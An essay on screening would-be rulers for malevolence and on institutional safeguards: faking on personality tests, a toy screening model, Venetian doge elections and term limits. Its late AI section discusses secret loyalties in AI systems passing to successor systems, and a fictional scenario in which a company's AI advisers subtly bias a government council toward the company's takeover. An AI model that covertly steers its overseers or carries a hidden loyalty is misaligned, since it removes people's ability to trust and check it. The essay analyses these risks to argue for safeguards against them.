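People usually judge a leader by the impression he makes in person. Neville Chamberlain flew to Germany to meet Hitler in September 1938, and wrote to his sister that he saw hardness and ruthlessness in Hitler's face but thought he would keep his word. Chamberlain had better evidence in Hitler's record, which included having former allies murdered in 1934 and annexing Austria six months before the meeting. The following March, Hitler broke his agreement with Chamberlain and occupied Prague.

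Winston Churchill, who had been right about Hitler, later made the same mistake about Stalin, as did Harry Truman. Being right about Hitler may have made Churchill too sure of his own judgement. Churchill and Truman may have praised Stalin partly for diplomatic reasons, but diplomacy is a less likely explanation for Chamberlain's letter, which he wrote privately to his family.

Closer acquaintance doesn't always help identify dangerous people. The American journalist Edgar Snow stayed with the Chinese Communists in 1936 and then wrote *Red Star over China*, which described Mao extremely favourably. Althaus and Baumann think the book may partly explain why so many Westerners and Chinese admired Mao until at least the 1940s.

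These are famous mistakes, so they can't show how often politicians judge one another correctly. But in experiments reported in 2021, Olderbak and colleagues also found that people were only slightly better than chance at recognising psychopathy from a first impression, and worse at recognising the cold, manipulative kind than the impulsive kind. *What is malevolence?* suggests that kind people may be especially bad at this because they assume that others are like them.

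### Questionnaires when a job is at stake

The table compares the main alternatives to personal judgement.

| Method | What it can show | How a candidate could beat it | How well it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | How he describes himself | Give the answers a kinder person would give | Useful in anonymous research, unreliable when a job is at stake |
| Reports by associates | How he treats people who know him | Charm, bribe or threaten them | Better if the associates are safe from revenge |
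| Background check | Past lies, crimes and betrayals | Destroy records and silence witnesses | Accuracy for malevolence unknown |
| Covert behavioural test | What he does when he thinks nobody is testing him | Behave well whenever he suspects a test | Shows real conduct, but in few situations |
| Brain and body measures | Automatic reactions to other people's pain | Probably difficult | Some differences between groups, not yet reliable for one person |

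Questionnaires are the cheapest method and the easiest to fake. *How much can people fake on the dark triad?* combined experiments in which researchers asked people to make a good impression. On average, their scores fell by 0.56 standard deviations for primary psychopathy, the cold and manipulative kind, and by 0.96 for secondary psychopathy, the impulsive kind. People can fake their scores on dark traits about as well as on ordinary traits such as conscientiousness.

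Real applicants also improve their answers. *Faking by actual applicants on personality tests* combined 20 studies of people who took a personality test once as applicants and once when little depended on it. They gave moderately more flattering answers as applicants, and the difference was larger in studies where the application came first. *Faking in High-Stakes Personality Assessments*, published in 2026, reports that faking also changes how people rank, so testers can't correct for it just by moving the cut-off. *Testing personality in student selection* found that whether applicants faked depended on their dispositions and not on the situation.

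Some people with dark traits don't try to hide them. *People hide psychopathy but highlight narcissism when trying to look good* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study with a simulated job application in which some people concealed their antisocial traits, while strong narcissists emphasised their narcissism. A narcissist may consider his belief in his own greatness a qualification. Questionnaires might therefore detect narcissism better than psychopathy, although a candidate for high office would probably have advisers to tell him which answers sound bad.

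Psychologists have tried to make faking harder with forced-choice tests, in which a person has to choose between statements that sound about equally good or bad, such as "I lose my temper" and "I forget people's birthdays". Cao and Drasgow (2019), in *Does Forcing Reduce Faking?*, combined studies of such tests and found that scores rose by only 0.06 standard deviations when the stakes were high. This is encouraging, but it is an average over many traits and jobs. A politician who knows the test measures callousness can still pick whichever statement sounds less callous. *Faking in High-Stakes Personality Assessments* proposes using the time people take to answer as a sign of faking, but someone who had rehearsed his answers might be hard to tell from an honest person this way.

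A candidate might also answer sincerely but be wrong about himself. The psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley, who wrote the first clinical description of psychopathy, claimed that psychopaths were completely unable to see themselves as others see them. *What is malevolence?* cites newer studies suggesting that people have at least partial insight into their dark traits. It still describes questionnaires as nearly useless for choosing leaders, because people who cheat on them are probably more dangerous than people who don't.

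### Asking the people who know him

Interviews have the same weakness. *A review of applicant faking in selection interviews* (Melchers, Roulin and Buehl, 2020) reports that most applicants fake to some degree, and that this tendency is related to dark triad traits. Some people with strong dark traits report that they fooled even their therapists, who usually spend much more time with them than the hour or two an interviewer has with a candidate.

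Former colleagues, subordinates and spouses have seen much more of a candidate than the people screening him have. Subordinates may be especially useful, since psychopathic managers sometimes impress only their superiors. But associates can lie too, perhaps because they hope for a place in the candidate's government or want revenge. *Faking good and bad on self-reports versus informant-reports of Dark Triad personality* (Walker and MacCann, 2024) examined faking in both self-reports and reports by other people.

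In a 2024 Effective Altruism Forum discussion, Clare Diane at first dismissed reports from people who know a candidate, because a sufficiently charming or frightening person could influence everyone who was asked. Another participant replied that people with these traits often have to keep changing jobs and friends because others find them out. Clare Diane accepted that reports could expose some of them, particularly before they have much power. She wanted the reports to be anonymous, and wanted the people reading them to know that narcissists tend to have devoted admirers. Because of these admirers, disagreement among the reports is a better warning than a low average. If five colleagues rate a candidate 5 out of 5 for honesty and five rate him 1, his average is 3, the same as if all ten had rated him 3.

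Background checks add evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Althaus and Baumann suggest hiring private investigators, and *What is malevolence?* proposes that investigative journalists examine people who seem about to gain a great deal of power, whether or not anyone suspects them. Such checks are expensive and can fail. Clare Diane mentions a claim that investigators overlooked warning signs before giving a security clearance to Edward Snowden, who later leaked American surveillance secrets. Snowden's case concerns secrecy rather than cruelty, but it suggests that even officials with wide investigative powers can miss warning signs.

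Screening can also fail because the people who see the evidence have reasons not to act on it. Lenin's notes about Stalin were in effect a report by an associate who had worked with him for years, but senior party members kept Stalin in office because he was useful to them. A test would have led them to remove him only if it had changed their interests as well as their beliefs.

### Covert tests and brain measures

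Some police forces test their officers' honesty in secret, so the officers can't prepare. For example, a stranger might hand an officer a lost wallet full of cash so that investigators can see whether he reports all of it. Clare Diane thinks such tests might be worth their high cost for very important posts. A candidate who expected to be tested might behave well all the time, which would be good for as long as it continued. But the testers would learn little about what he would do once he controlled the testers.

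Reactions that people can't easily control may be harder to fake. A tester could show a candidate pictures of people in pain and measure how much his pupils widened, how strongly he startled at a noise, or which parts of his brain became active. Clare Diane's list of promising methods includes work with children aged four to seven, in which researchers used weak pupil reactions to unpleasant images to predict later conduct problems. Measuring pupils is fairly cheap. Scanners for detailed brain imaging cost between $300,000 and $3 million, which is still little compared with the harm the wrong head of government could do.

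These methods are a long way from identifying an individual as malevolent. To learn what a malevolent brain looks like, researchers need to study people already known to be malevolent. Most of those are prisoners or patients, whose brains may differ from those of more self-controlled malevolent people. Althaus and Baumann also warn that many brain studies are too small to give results other researchers can reproduce. A weak reaction to pictures of injuries could also have an innocent cause, such as years of work as a surgeon.

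The optimists in the forum discussion argued that imperfect screening is probably better than none. They noted that institutions already accept security checks, lie detectors and pressure on politicians to publish their tax returns, and suggested trying new tests in small organisations first. A psychologist who had written his doctorate on the subject was much less hopeful because, in his experience, tests that are harder to fake also contain more random error, so a fakeable test often still assesses an individual better. He also disputed that psychologists had neglected the problem. Clare Diane shared his pessimism about questionnaires, but replied that brain and behavioural measures had received much less attention, and that a test for a few extremely powerful posts needn't be cheap or convenient.

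Althaus and Baumann think there is also little interest in testing because a ruthless negotiator may be good for his company or party even if he is bad for everyone else. They add that most people overestimate how well they can judge character, and so see little need for a test.

### What a good test could achieve

Suppose that 1,000 people compete for supreme power and 30 of them (3%) are malevolent. All 1,000 take a test that detects 80% of malevolent people and wrongly flags 10% of the others. The test flags 121 people, 24 of whom are malevolent, and passes 879, 6 of whom are malevolent. These accuracy figures are invented, and no existing test is known to reach them in such a setting.

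Only 20% of the people flagged are malevolent, because harmless candidates far outnumber malevolent ones and the test wrongly flags some of them. It would be unfair to call any of the 121 people flagged a psychopath on this evidence. But a flag raises the chance that someone is malevolent from 3% to 20%, which is a good reason to investigate them before giving them command of an army. *What is malevolence?* recommends thinking in probabilities like this, so that one can give someone a 30% chance of having strong dark traits without passing a final judgement on their character.

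Those who pass then enter a struggle, which the toy model represents as five rounds. Malevolent contenders are twice as likely to survive each round, so the struggle multiplies the odds of a malevolent winner by 32. Screening lowers the chance of a malevolent winner from about 50% to 18%, since the odds with screening are 6 ÷ 873 × 32, or about 0.22 to 1.

| Screening | Malevolent people who pass | Others who pass | Chance of a malevolent winner |
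|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 970 | 50% |
| One test, nobody fakes | 6 | 873 | 18% |
| One test, average faking | 12 | 873 | 30% |
| One test, skilled faking | 21 | 873 | 43% |
| Two tests, candidates must pass both | 1 | 786 | 5% |
| Two tests, candidates must pass at least one | 11 | 960 | 26% |

The row for average faking assumes that scores follow bell curves with the same spread, and that only the malevolent candidates fake, lowering their scores by 0.56 standard deviations, the average found for primary psychopathy in the experiments. Detection then falls from 80% to about 61%. With skilled faking it falls to 30%, which would require the candidates to lower their scores by about 1.4 standard deviations. That is more than twice the experimental average, but people who fight their way to supreme power are probably better than average at lying.

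The rows with two tests assume that the tests are equally accurate and that their errors are independent. Clare Diane hopes to combine methods whose mistakes are unrelated, and the table shows how much this would help. A questionnaire and an interview would probably miss the same people, because charm and preparation help with both. The errors of a pupil test and a search of court records might be closer to independent. Excluding everyone who fails either test would also bar 184 of the harmless people, or nearly a fifth.

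A test is useful only if it detects the kind of malevolent person who would otherwise win, so skilled faking could be even worse than the table suggests. Suppose the 9 malevolent people whom the test still detects are impulsive and careless, and would have had no advantage in the struggle. If the 30 malevolent candidates have the same total advantage as before, each of the 21 who pass must be about 45 times as likely to win as an ordinary contender, rather than 32 times. The chance of a malevolent winner is then about 52%, slightly higher than without screening, because the test has also removed 97 harmless competitors.

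### Selecting against dark traits before birth

Althaus and Baumann also discuss preventing extreme dark traits genetically, for instance by not implanting embryos whose genes put them above the 99th percentile of estimated risk. They don't advocate genetic enhancement in itself, but argue that if people start selecting embryos, particularly for very high intelligence, it would be important not to create brilliant sadists and psychopaths. Genes account for roughly 30–50% of the differences in adult personality, but researchers know too little about which genes matter, and Althaus and Baumann expect selection on personality to be difficult. They also warn that people have committed numerous atrocities in trying to create a "better" kind of human, and that a government could label rebelliousness an antisocial trait and breed an obedient population, which would make totalitarianism easier. Powerful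 classes might use the technology to entrench themselves, enhanced and ordinary people might come to despise each other, and overly trusting people would be easy to exploit. Althaus and Baumann therefore think public campaigning for such selection would be premature, though they favour more research on the genetics of these traits and on avoiding the dangers.

### Objections to screening leaders

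Screening can discriminate against people for traits they didn't choose and may never have acted on. Althaus and Baumann reply that employers already select for intelligence, which is also partly innate. The comparison is imperfect, because intelligence usually helps someone do the job, while a callous person who has always treated others decently may do it perfectly well. A better reply is that nobody is entitled to rule a country, and that one ruined career is a small harm compared with a dictatorship. This argument supports screening for a handful of posts, but not testing every clerk, and critics fear that tests for leaders would make personality testing normal everywhere. Judging candidates by what they have done, instead of by brain scans, would answer much of the objection about discrimination.

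A government could also use the tests to discredit its opponents. Soviet psychiatrists declared General Pyotr Grigorenko, a critic of the government, mentally ill, and the state confined him in psychiatric hospitals for years. Althaus and Baumann hope that a valid and trusted test would settle such disputes objectively, as experiments do in science. Someone falsely accused could then ask independent experts to test him again. That would protect people only where independent experts can work and publish freely, and a dictator's false diagnosis might sound more convincing if people knew that accurate tests existed.

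Whoever appoints the testers can decide who passes. In the 1920s a screening office for Soviet officials would probably have come under the General Secretary, Stalin, who could have filled it with his supporters and used it to exclude Bukharin. Testing people early in their careers would help, because a young officer or a new member of parliament has little influence over the examiners. Several independent bodies could also test the same candidate and publish their results. But parties may prefer to suppress a bad result if they expect the candidate to win. Althaus and Baumann also raise the possibility that some voters want their leaders to be at least moderately malevolent, in which case publishing a bad result might even help the candidate.

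Institutions can screen people who rise through them, but no one can make a coup leader take a test when he is about to seize power. An army can test officers before giving them command of troops near the capital, and an AI company can test the few employees who could take control of its systems. Lenin and Hitler would have avoided such checks because they led their own movements. Screening might even lead some people to use force, since an ambitious colonel has less to lose from a coup if he learns that a test has ended his career.

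## Institutional safeguards against malevolent rulers

A rule that no president may serve more than eight years applies whatever the president's character, so nobody has to judge that character to enforce it. Rules like this avoid the main weakness of personality tests, which is that candidates can pass them by lying about themselves. Some safeguards make power harder to seize, some change who gains it legally, and others limit what a ruler can do with it. Althaus and Baumann think people have probably already found many of the most promising safeguards, including democracy and the separation of powers, since much of political science is about keeping power out of the wrong hands.

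### Making power harder to seize

According to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, a few battalions have sometimes been enough to take over a country, because the plotters persuaded other forces not to intervene. One remedy is to divide military command, so that no general controls all the troops near the capital and a plotter has to win over several people with different superiors.

Dividing military command protects whoever is in power, including a tyrant. Saddam Hussein kept several separate forces, partly so that the regular army couldn't overthrow him. Divided command also does little to stop a president who lawfully commands all the forces and wants to abolish the limits on his own power.

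On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament building. The constitution lets a majority of parliament end martial law, and 190 members got inside and voted unanimously to do so. Many soldiers had moved slowly or avoided using force. Yoon lifted martial law within hours, and the Constitutional Court removed him from office the following April. The constitutional rule would have been of little use if the troops had kept the members out, so it was not the only reason the attempt failed.

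80,000 Hours observes that mature democracies almost never have coups and that democracies rarely turn into full dictatorships. This doesn't show which of their institutions prevent these outcomes. Mature democracies also tend to be rich and peaceful, and a country with frequent coups may never become a mature democracy. Comparisons of armies have a different bias, because the rulers who divide military command are often those who already fear a coup. A convincing study would need countries that changed one rule for reasons unrelated to the risk of a coup.

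Althaus and Baumann also want to reduce political instability, since revolutions give malevolent people a chance to take power. War between great powers is one cause of revolutions. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* gives a crude count in which more than 70% of the major revolutions between 1900 and 2010 happened during great power conflicts or as a direct result of them. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how much of the period involved great power conflict. If great powers were in conflict for 70% of those years, about 70% of revolutions would be expected to happen in them even if conflict had no effect. The Russian Revolution of 1917 is better evidence, because the First World War had plainly exhausted Russia's army and economy.

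### Election, inheritance and lot

Rulers chosen by lot or inheritance should be about as malevolent as the general population, which may make them less malevolent than the winners of a ruthless contest. Althaus and Baumann point out that a good selection procedure could do better still by favouring people who are kinder than average.

| Method | Chance of a malevolent ruler | Main advantage | Main danger |
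|---|---|---|---|
| Election | Above or below the base rate, depending on what voters notice and reward | Voters can remove a bad ruler | Charming or frightening candidates may win |
| Inheritance | Near the base rate, higher if the founder was malevolent | No contest, if the rules name one heir | Heirs may fight, and a bad one may rule for life |
| Lot | The base rate | Nobody can campaign for the job or bribe his way into it | The winner may be incompetent, or somebody may rig the draw |

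Hereditary succession prevents a contest for power only when the rules determine the heir. The Ottoman Empire long had no such rule, and Mehmed III had his 19 brothers killed when he became sultan in 1595. Heirs may also resemble a ruthless founder. Suppose genes account for 40% of the differences in callousness, and a founder is two standard deviations above average while his wife is average. Leaving aside what their child learns at court, the child would be about 0.4 standard deviations above average and have roughly a 5% chance of being at least as callous as the founder, compared with about 2% for the general population.

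Choosing by lot is safer for a group than for a single ruler. If 3% of people are malevolent, a single ruler drawn by lot has a 3% chance of being malevolent. A council of eleven has a 28% chance of including at least one malevolent member, but only about 3 chances in 10 million of a malevolent majority. This protection depends on the members thinking for themselves, and one skilled manipulator might dominate ten people with no experience of politics.

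Elections give voters time to compare candidates and a way to correct their mistakes. Althaus and Baumann think democracies plausibly choose more trustworthy and benevolent leaders than other systems. They would also like more women to hold high office, since dark traits are more common among men. But politicians whom experts rate as callous and narcissistic have won many elections, so how elections work may matter as much as having them.

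The political scientist Lee Drutman favours proportional representation, in which a party's share of seats matches its share of votes. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* suggests this would help because a politician who calls every other party evil has trouble finding coalition partners. Weimar Germany fits this argument poorly. It had proportional representation, yet the combined vote share of the Communists and Nazis rose from 13% in 1928 to 56% in 1933, and conservative politicians accepted Hitler as a coalition partner.

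### How Venice chose its doges

Venice combined lot and voting to choose its doge, who held office for life. At the start of the thirteenth century, a candidate needed only a simple majority in a committee of 40. Two families, the Tiepolos and the Dandolos, came to dominate the office, according to the Center for Election Science's *The Early History of Approval Voting 1268 to 1797*. In 1268 Venice adopted a much longer procedure, which it kept until Napoleon ended the republic in 1797. *How the Republic of Venice chose its Doge* (Molinari 2020) lists the procedure's ten rounds.

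| Round | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1 | The Great Council, an assembly of nobles, drew 30 of its members by lot |
| 2 | A second draw reduced the 30 to 9 |
| 3 | The 9 elected 40 people, each of whom needed 7 votes |
| 4 | A draw reduced the 40 to 12 |
| 5 | The 12 elected 25 people, each of whom needed 9 votes |
| 6 | A draw reduced the 25 to 9 |
| 7 | The 9 elected 45 people, each of whom needed 7 votes |
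| 8 | A draw reduced the 45 to 11 |
| 9 | The 11 elected 41 people, each of whom needed 9 votes |
| 10 | The 41 elected the doge, who needed 25 votes |

Molinari thinks the purpose was to stop any family or clique from installing its own candidate and gaining permanent control. The draws made bribery difficult because nobody knew in advance whose votes would count. The republic also secluded the voters during the election.

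The high thresholds forced factions to bargain. With simple majority voting among the 45 people chosen in round 7, a faction holding 27 of those places could have chosen the doge. Under the Venetian rules, it could choose the final 41 electors by itself only if it held at least 9 of the 11 places drawn in round 8, and the chance of that was only about 9%. Otherwise it had to make concessions to outsiders.

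Mowbray and Gollmann (2007) found in *Electing the Doge of Venice* that Venice's procedure for choosing its doge gave minorities some opportunities and made voters somewhat harder to corrupt, while more popular candidates were still more likely to win. They also describe the procedure as complicated and slow. They analyze how the rules should work, so their findings don't establish how much difference the rules made in practice.

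No later doge made himself a monarch, and the republic lasted another five centuries. Coggins and Perali (1998), in *64% Majority Rule in Ducal Venice*, argue that the supermajority requirement contributed to this. They rely on a theorem that, under certain assumptions about voters' preferences, a high enough threshold prevents cycles in which voters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. This is a plausible reason for the procedure to work, but one republic's history isn't enough to test it. Venice was also rich, its lagoon protected it from invasion, and its laws strictly limited what a doge could do.

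Some events count against the procedure. The first doge elected under it was another Tiepolo. In 1355 Marino Faliero, elected the year before, plotted to make himself prince. The Council of Ten, the state security committee, learned of the plot and had him beheaded. The procedure had failed to exclude a man willing to seize power, and other institutions had to stop him. The system also kept government in the hands of a closed group of noble families, so its stability doesn't prove it was just.

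### Limits on a ruler in office

The separation of powers puts laws, money, courts and armed force under different bodies, so a cruel order needs the cooperation of people the ruler can't dismiss. This fails if one person gains control of all appointments or, like Stalin, arrests the people who could remove him.

Term limits also need people with a reason to enforce them. From 1940 every Mexican president left after a single six-year term, although the same party won every presidential election until 2000. They left partly because other ambitious politicians in the party wanted their turn. By 2018, Xi Jinping had few colleagues strong enough to object when China's parliament abolished the two-term limit on the presidency. This check doesn't depend on foreign rivals, because a world government could also have ambitious politicians who want their turn.

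However, shorter terms put more people in power, which makes it more likely that at least one of them is malevolent. This would be especially serious in a singleton. Suppose each new ruler has a 3% chance of being malevolent. With 25-year terms, a century has four rulers and an 11% chance of at least one malevolent ruler. With four-year terms, it has 25 rulers and a 53% chance. Malevolent people would rule for 3% of the time on average in either case. If such a ruler needs ten years to get rid of everyone who could stop him, a four-year term ends before he succeeds. But if advanced technology let him make his rule permanent in a month, shorter terms would only give more people the opportunity to do so.

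### Safeguards for powerful AI

Yoon's soldiers could hesitate, whereas an army of obedient machines would have carried out his orders. *AI-enabled coups* therefore recommends that developers build AI that refuses to help with a coup. Its model specification, the document setting out how it should behave, would forbid such help even if company executives or government officials ordered it. Althaus and his colleagues endorse the idea in their essay on fanaticism. They also mention a related proposal to build AI that follows the law, which would rule out helping with coups because they are illegal.

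A system that only checked whether an order was legal would be easy to misuse. The German parliament itself passed the law that let Hitler's government legislate without it. A better system would also refuse to help arrest opposition deputies or cancel an election, even if a new decree allowed it. Somebody would have to decide in advance which orders the system should refuse, and a mistake might stop a legitimate government from acting in a real emergency.

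*AI-enabled coups* also recommends auditing AI systems for secret loyalties. 80,000 Hours warns that outsiders may find such a loyalty very hard to detect if one company's AI is much more advanced than anyone else's. A system with a secret loyalty could also pass it on to later systems it helps build. Auditing should therefore start early, while outsiders still have tools good enough to detect these loyalties.

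Information security makes it harder for a foreign government to steal a powerful AI system, and for an insider to tamper with its training. Shared access would prevent one small group from having the best systems to itself. Developers could release a system widely if that was safe, or otherwise give access to several trusted bodies, such as Congress and independent auditors. A parliament with good AI advisers could better check what a president's advisers told him. 80,000 Hours also recommends stronger protection for whistleblowers and contracts between governments and AI companies that give neither side too much influence.

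Compute governance means tracking and controlling the chips that AI systems run on. Althaus and his colleagues compare chips to uranium. International controls on uranium slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, which only nine states have. Governments could restrict exports of advanced chips, prevent smuggling, verify where chips are, and keep the most important data centres out of autocracies, where a ruler could seize them.

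Chip controls could conflict with the aim of sharing power. If they leave most of the world's advanced AI in the United States, they keep it away from foreign dictators but increase the amount a future American dictator could seize. This is one reason Althaus and his colleagues consider it crucial to safeguard American democracy. 80,000 Hours suggests building data centres in other democracies too, so that no single government controls them all.

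By early 2026 governments and developers had adopted some of these measures, often for other reasons. The United States had restricted exports of advanced chips, mainly to hold back China. Anthropic trained its Claude models to follow written principles, a method that could be used to give a ban on coups priority over an executive's orders. Standards varied between companies, and in July 2025 Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, called itself "MechaHitler". *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* argues, citing an analysis by the research organisation RAND, that AI companies were unprepared for attacks by the most capable states. 80,000 Hours knew of only a few dozen people working to prevent AI from concentrating power and, as of September 2025, of one public grant programme for such work, worth $4 million.

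### When a safety authority becomes the prize

Someone has to run the audits and decide who gets the chips. A ruthless person would have strong reason to seek control of an authority that could inspect every data centre and shut down dangerous systems. 80,000 Hours concedes that government oversight might make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for officials to do so. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* imagined leaders putting their own allies in charge of AI companies in the name of preventing a coup. The commenter did not endorse this cynical scenario, but Stalin similarly rose to power through a post that his colleagues considered administrative.

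80,000 Hours describes a fictional scenario in which such a capture happens without violence or a coup. The American government fears that China will overtake it, and puts all American AI development under a council of officials and executives. The leading company, Apex, gets three of the nine seats. It also supplies the council's security systems and AI advisers, which subtly favour Apex, so its executives influence nearly everything the other members read. When the president tries to block a merger that would give Apex 60% of the country's AI computing power, the council's economic models predict disaster and the attempt fails.

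There are still serious reasons to want a strong authority. A single developer would have no competitors to race, so it could take more time over safety. A world under one power would have no great power wars, and fewer people could get hold of technology for making biological weapons. 80,000 Hours replies that regulation and international agreements might reduce these dangers without concentrating power so much. It adds that competing to become the single developer could make everybody more reckless.

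The danger of capture is greatest in a singleton, because no foreign journalists or governments could put pressure on officials who abused their powers. A singleton's internal checks would therefore have to work the first time a capable person tried to break them, with no foreign example to learn from beforehand.

### Writing the constitution first

Supporters of a world constitution can reply that states should agree on the checks before they give up their armies. Until then, each state can refuse to join, so it can demand a veto, an independent court or a share of control over the AI systems. Small American states used similar leverage in 1787 to insist on equal votes in the Senate, and the US Constitution says that no state can lose its equal vote without its consent. That promise has held for more than two centuries, though the United States, unlike a world government, had foreign rivals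 throughout.

A singleton's constitution could require several independent bodies to approve any use of force, with some members elected and others chosen by lot. If the world's AI systems refused orders that lacked this approval, a president who captured one body would still need approval from the others. This is a stronger protection than written rules alone, which officials can ignore, but it depends on the AI systems working as intended.

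A global authority might also need to stop an attack within hours, before several bodies could meet. One possible compromise is South Korea's rule, under which the president can act immediately and parliament can end the emergency the same night. States could also transfer their powers in stages and keep the right to withdraw until the checks had survived a real attempt to break them.

Althaus and his colleagues propose a founding charter for the period after AI surpasses humans. They think its most important provision might be a ban on deliberately inflicting extreme, involuntary suffering on any sentient being. The ban would matter most if people settled space and each group governed its own territory. Complete independence would let a sadist or fanatic do as he liked within his territory. Deciding everything by a common vote would give everyone some protection, but fanatics would also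 have a vote. Since some people seem to favour eternal punishment, as the survey about hell suggests, a simple majority should not be able to repeal the ban.

A charter that nobody could change would itself be a form of lock-in. 80,000 Hours asks readers to imagine that the moral blind spots of the Romans or Victorians had become permanent policy. A safer charter would therefore entrench very little, perhaps only the ban on torture and the means of removing a ruler, and leave everything else open to revision.

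### How much priority the problem receives

80,000 Hours rated extreme power concentration "highest priority" in 2026. Its *Risks from malevolent actors* gives malevolent actors the lower rating "sometimes recommended", because the organisation knows of fewer good opportunities to work on that problem. This difference makes sense because many safeguards against concentrated power would also stop a malevolent person without anyone having to identify that person.

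80,000 Hours gives several reasons for the high rating. It thinks AI could plausibly replace most workers and give one group a large lead, which would leave almost everyone else without political influence. The people who seized power might well be malevolent or extremely selfish, and AI could help them keep it for a very long time. Very few people work on the problem. 80,000 Hours is unsure how much they can achieve, because the economic forces may be too strong and people in authority could remove safeguards that inconvenience them. But it has some hope because most powerful people would also lose if one small group seized power.

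For now, it advises most people to keep the danger in mind instead of working on it directly. Publicity could give ambitious people the idea of seizing power, and anyone who expects others to seize it has a reason to try first.
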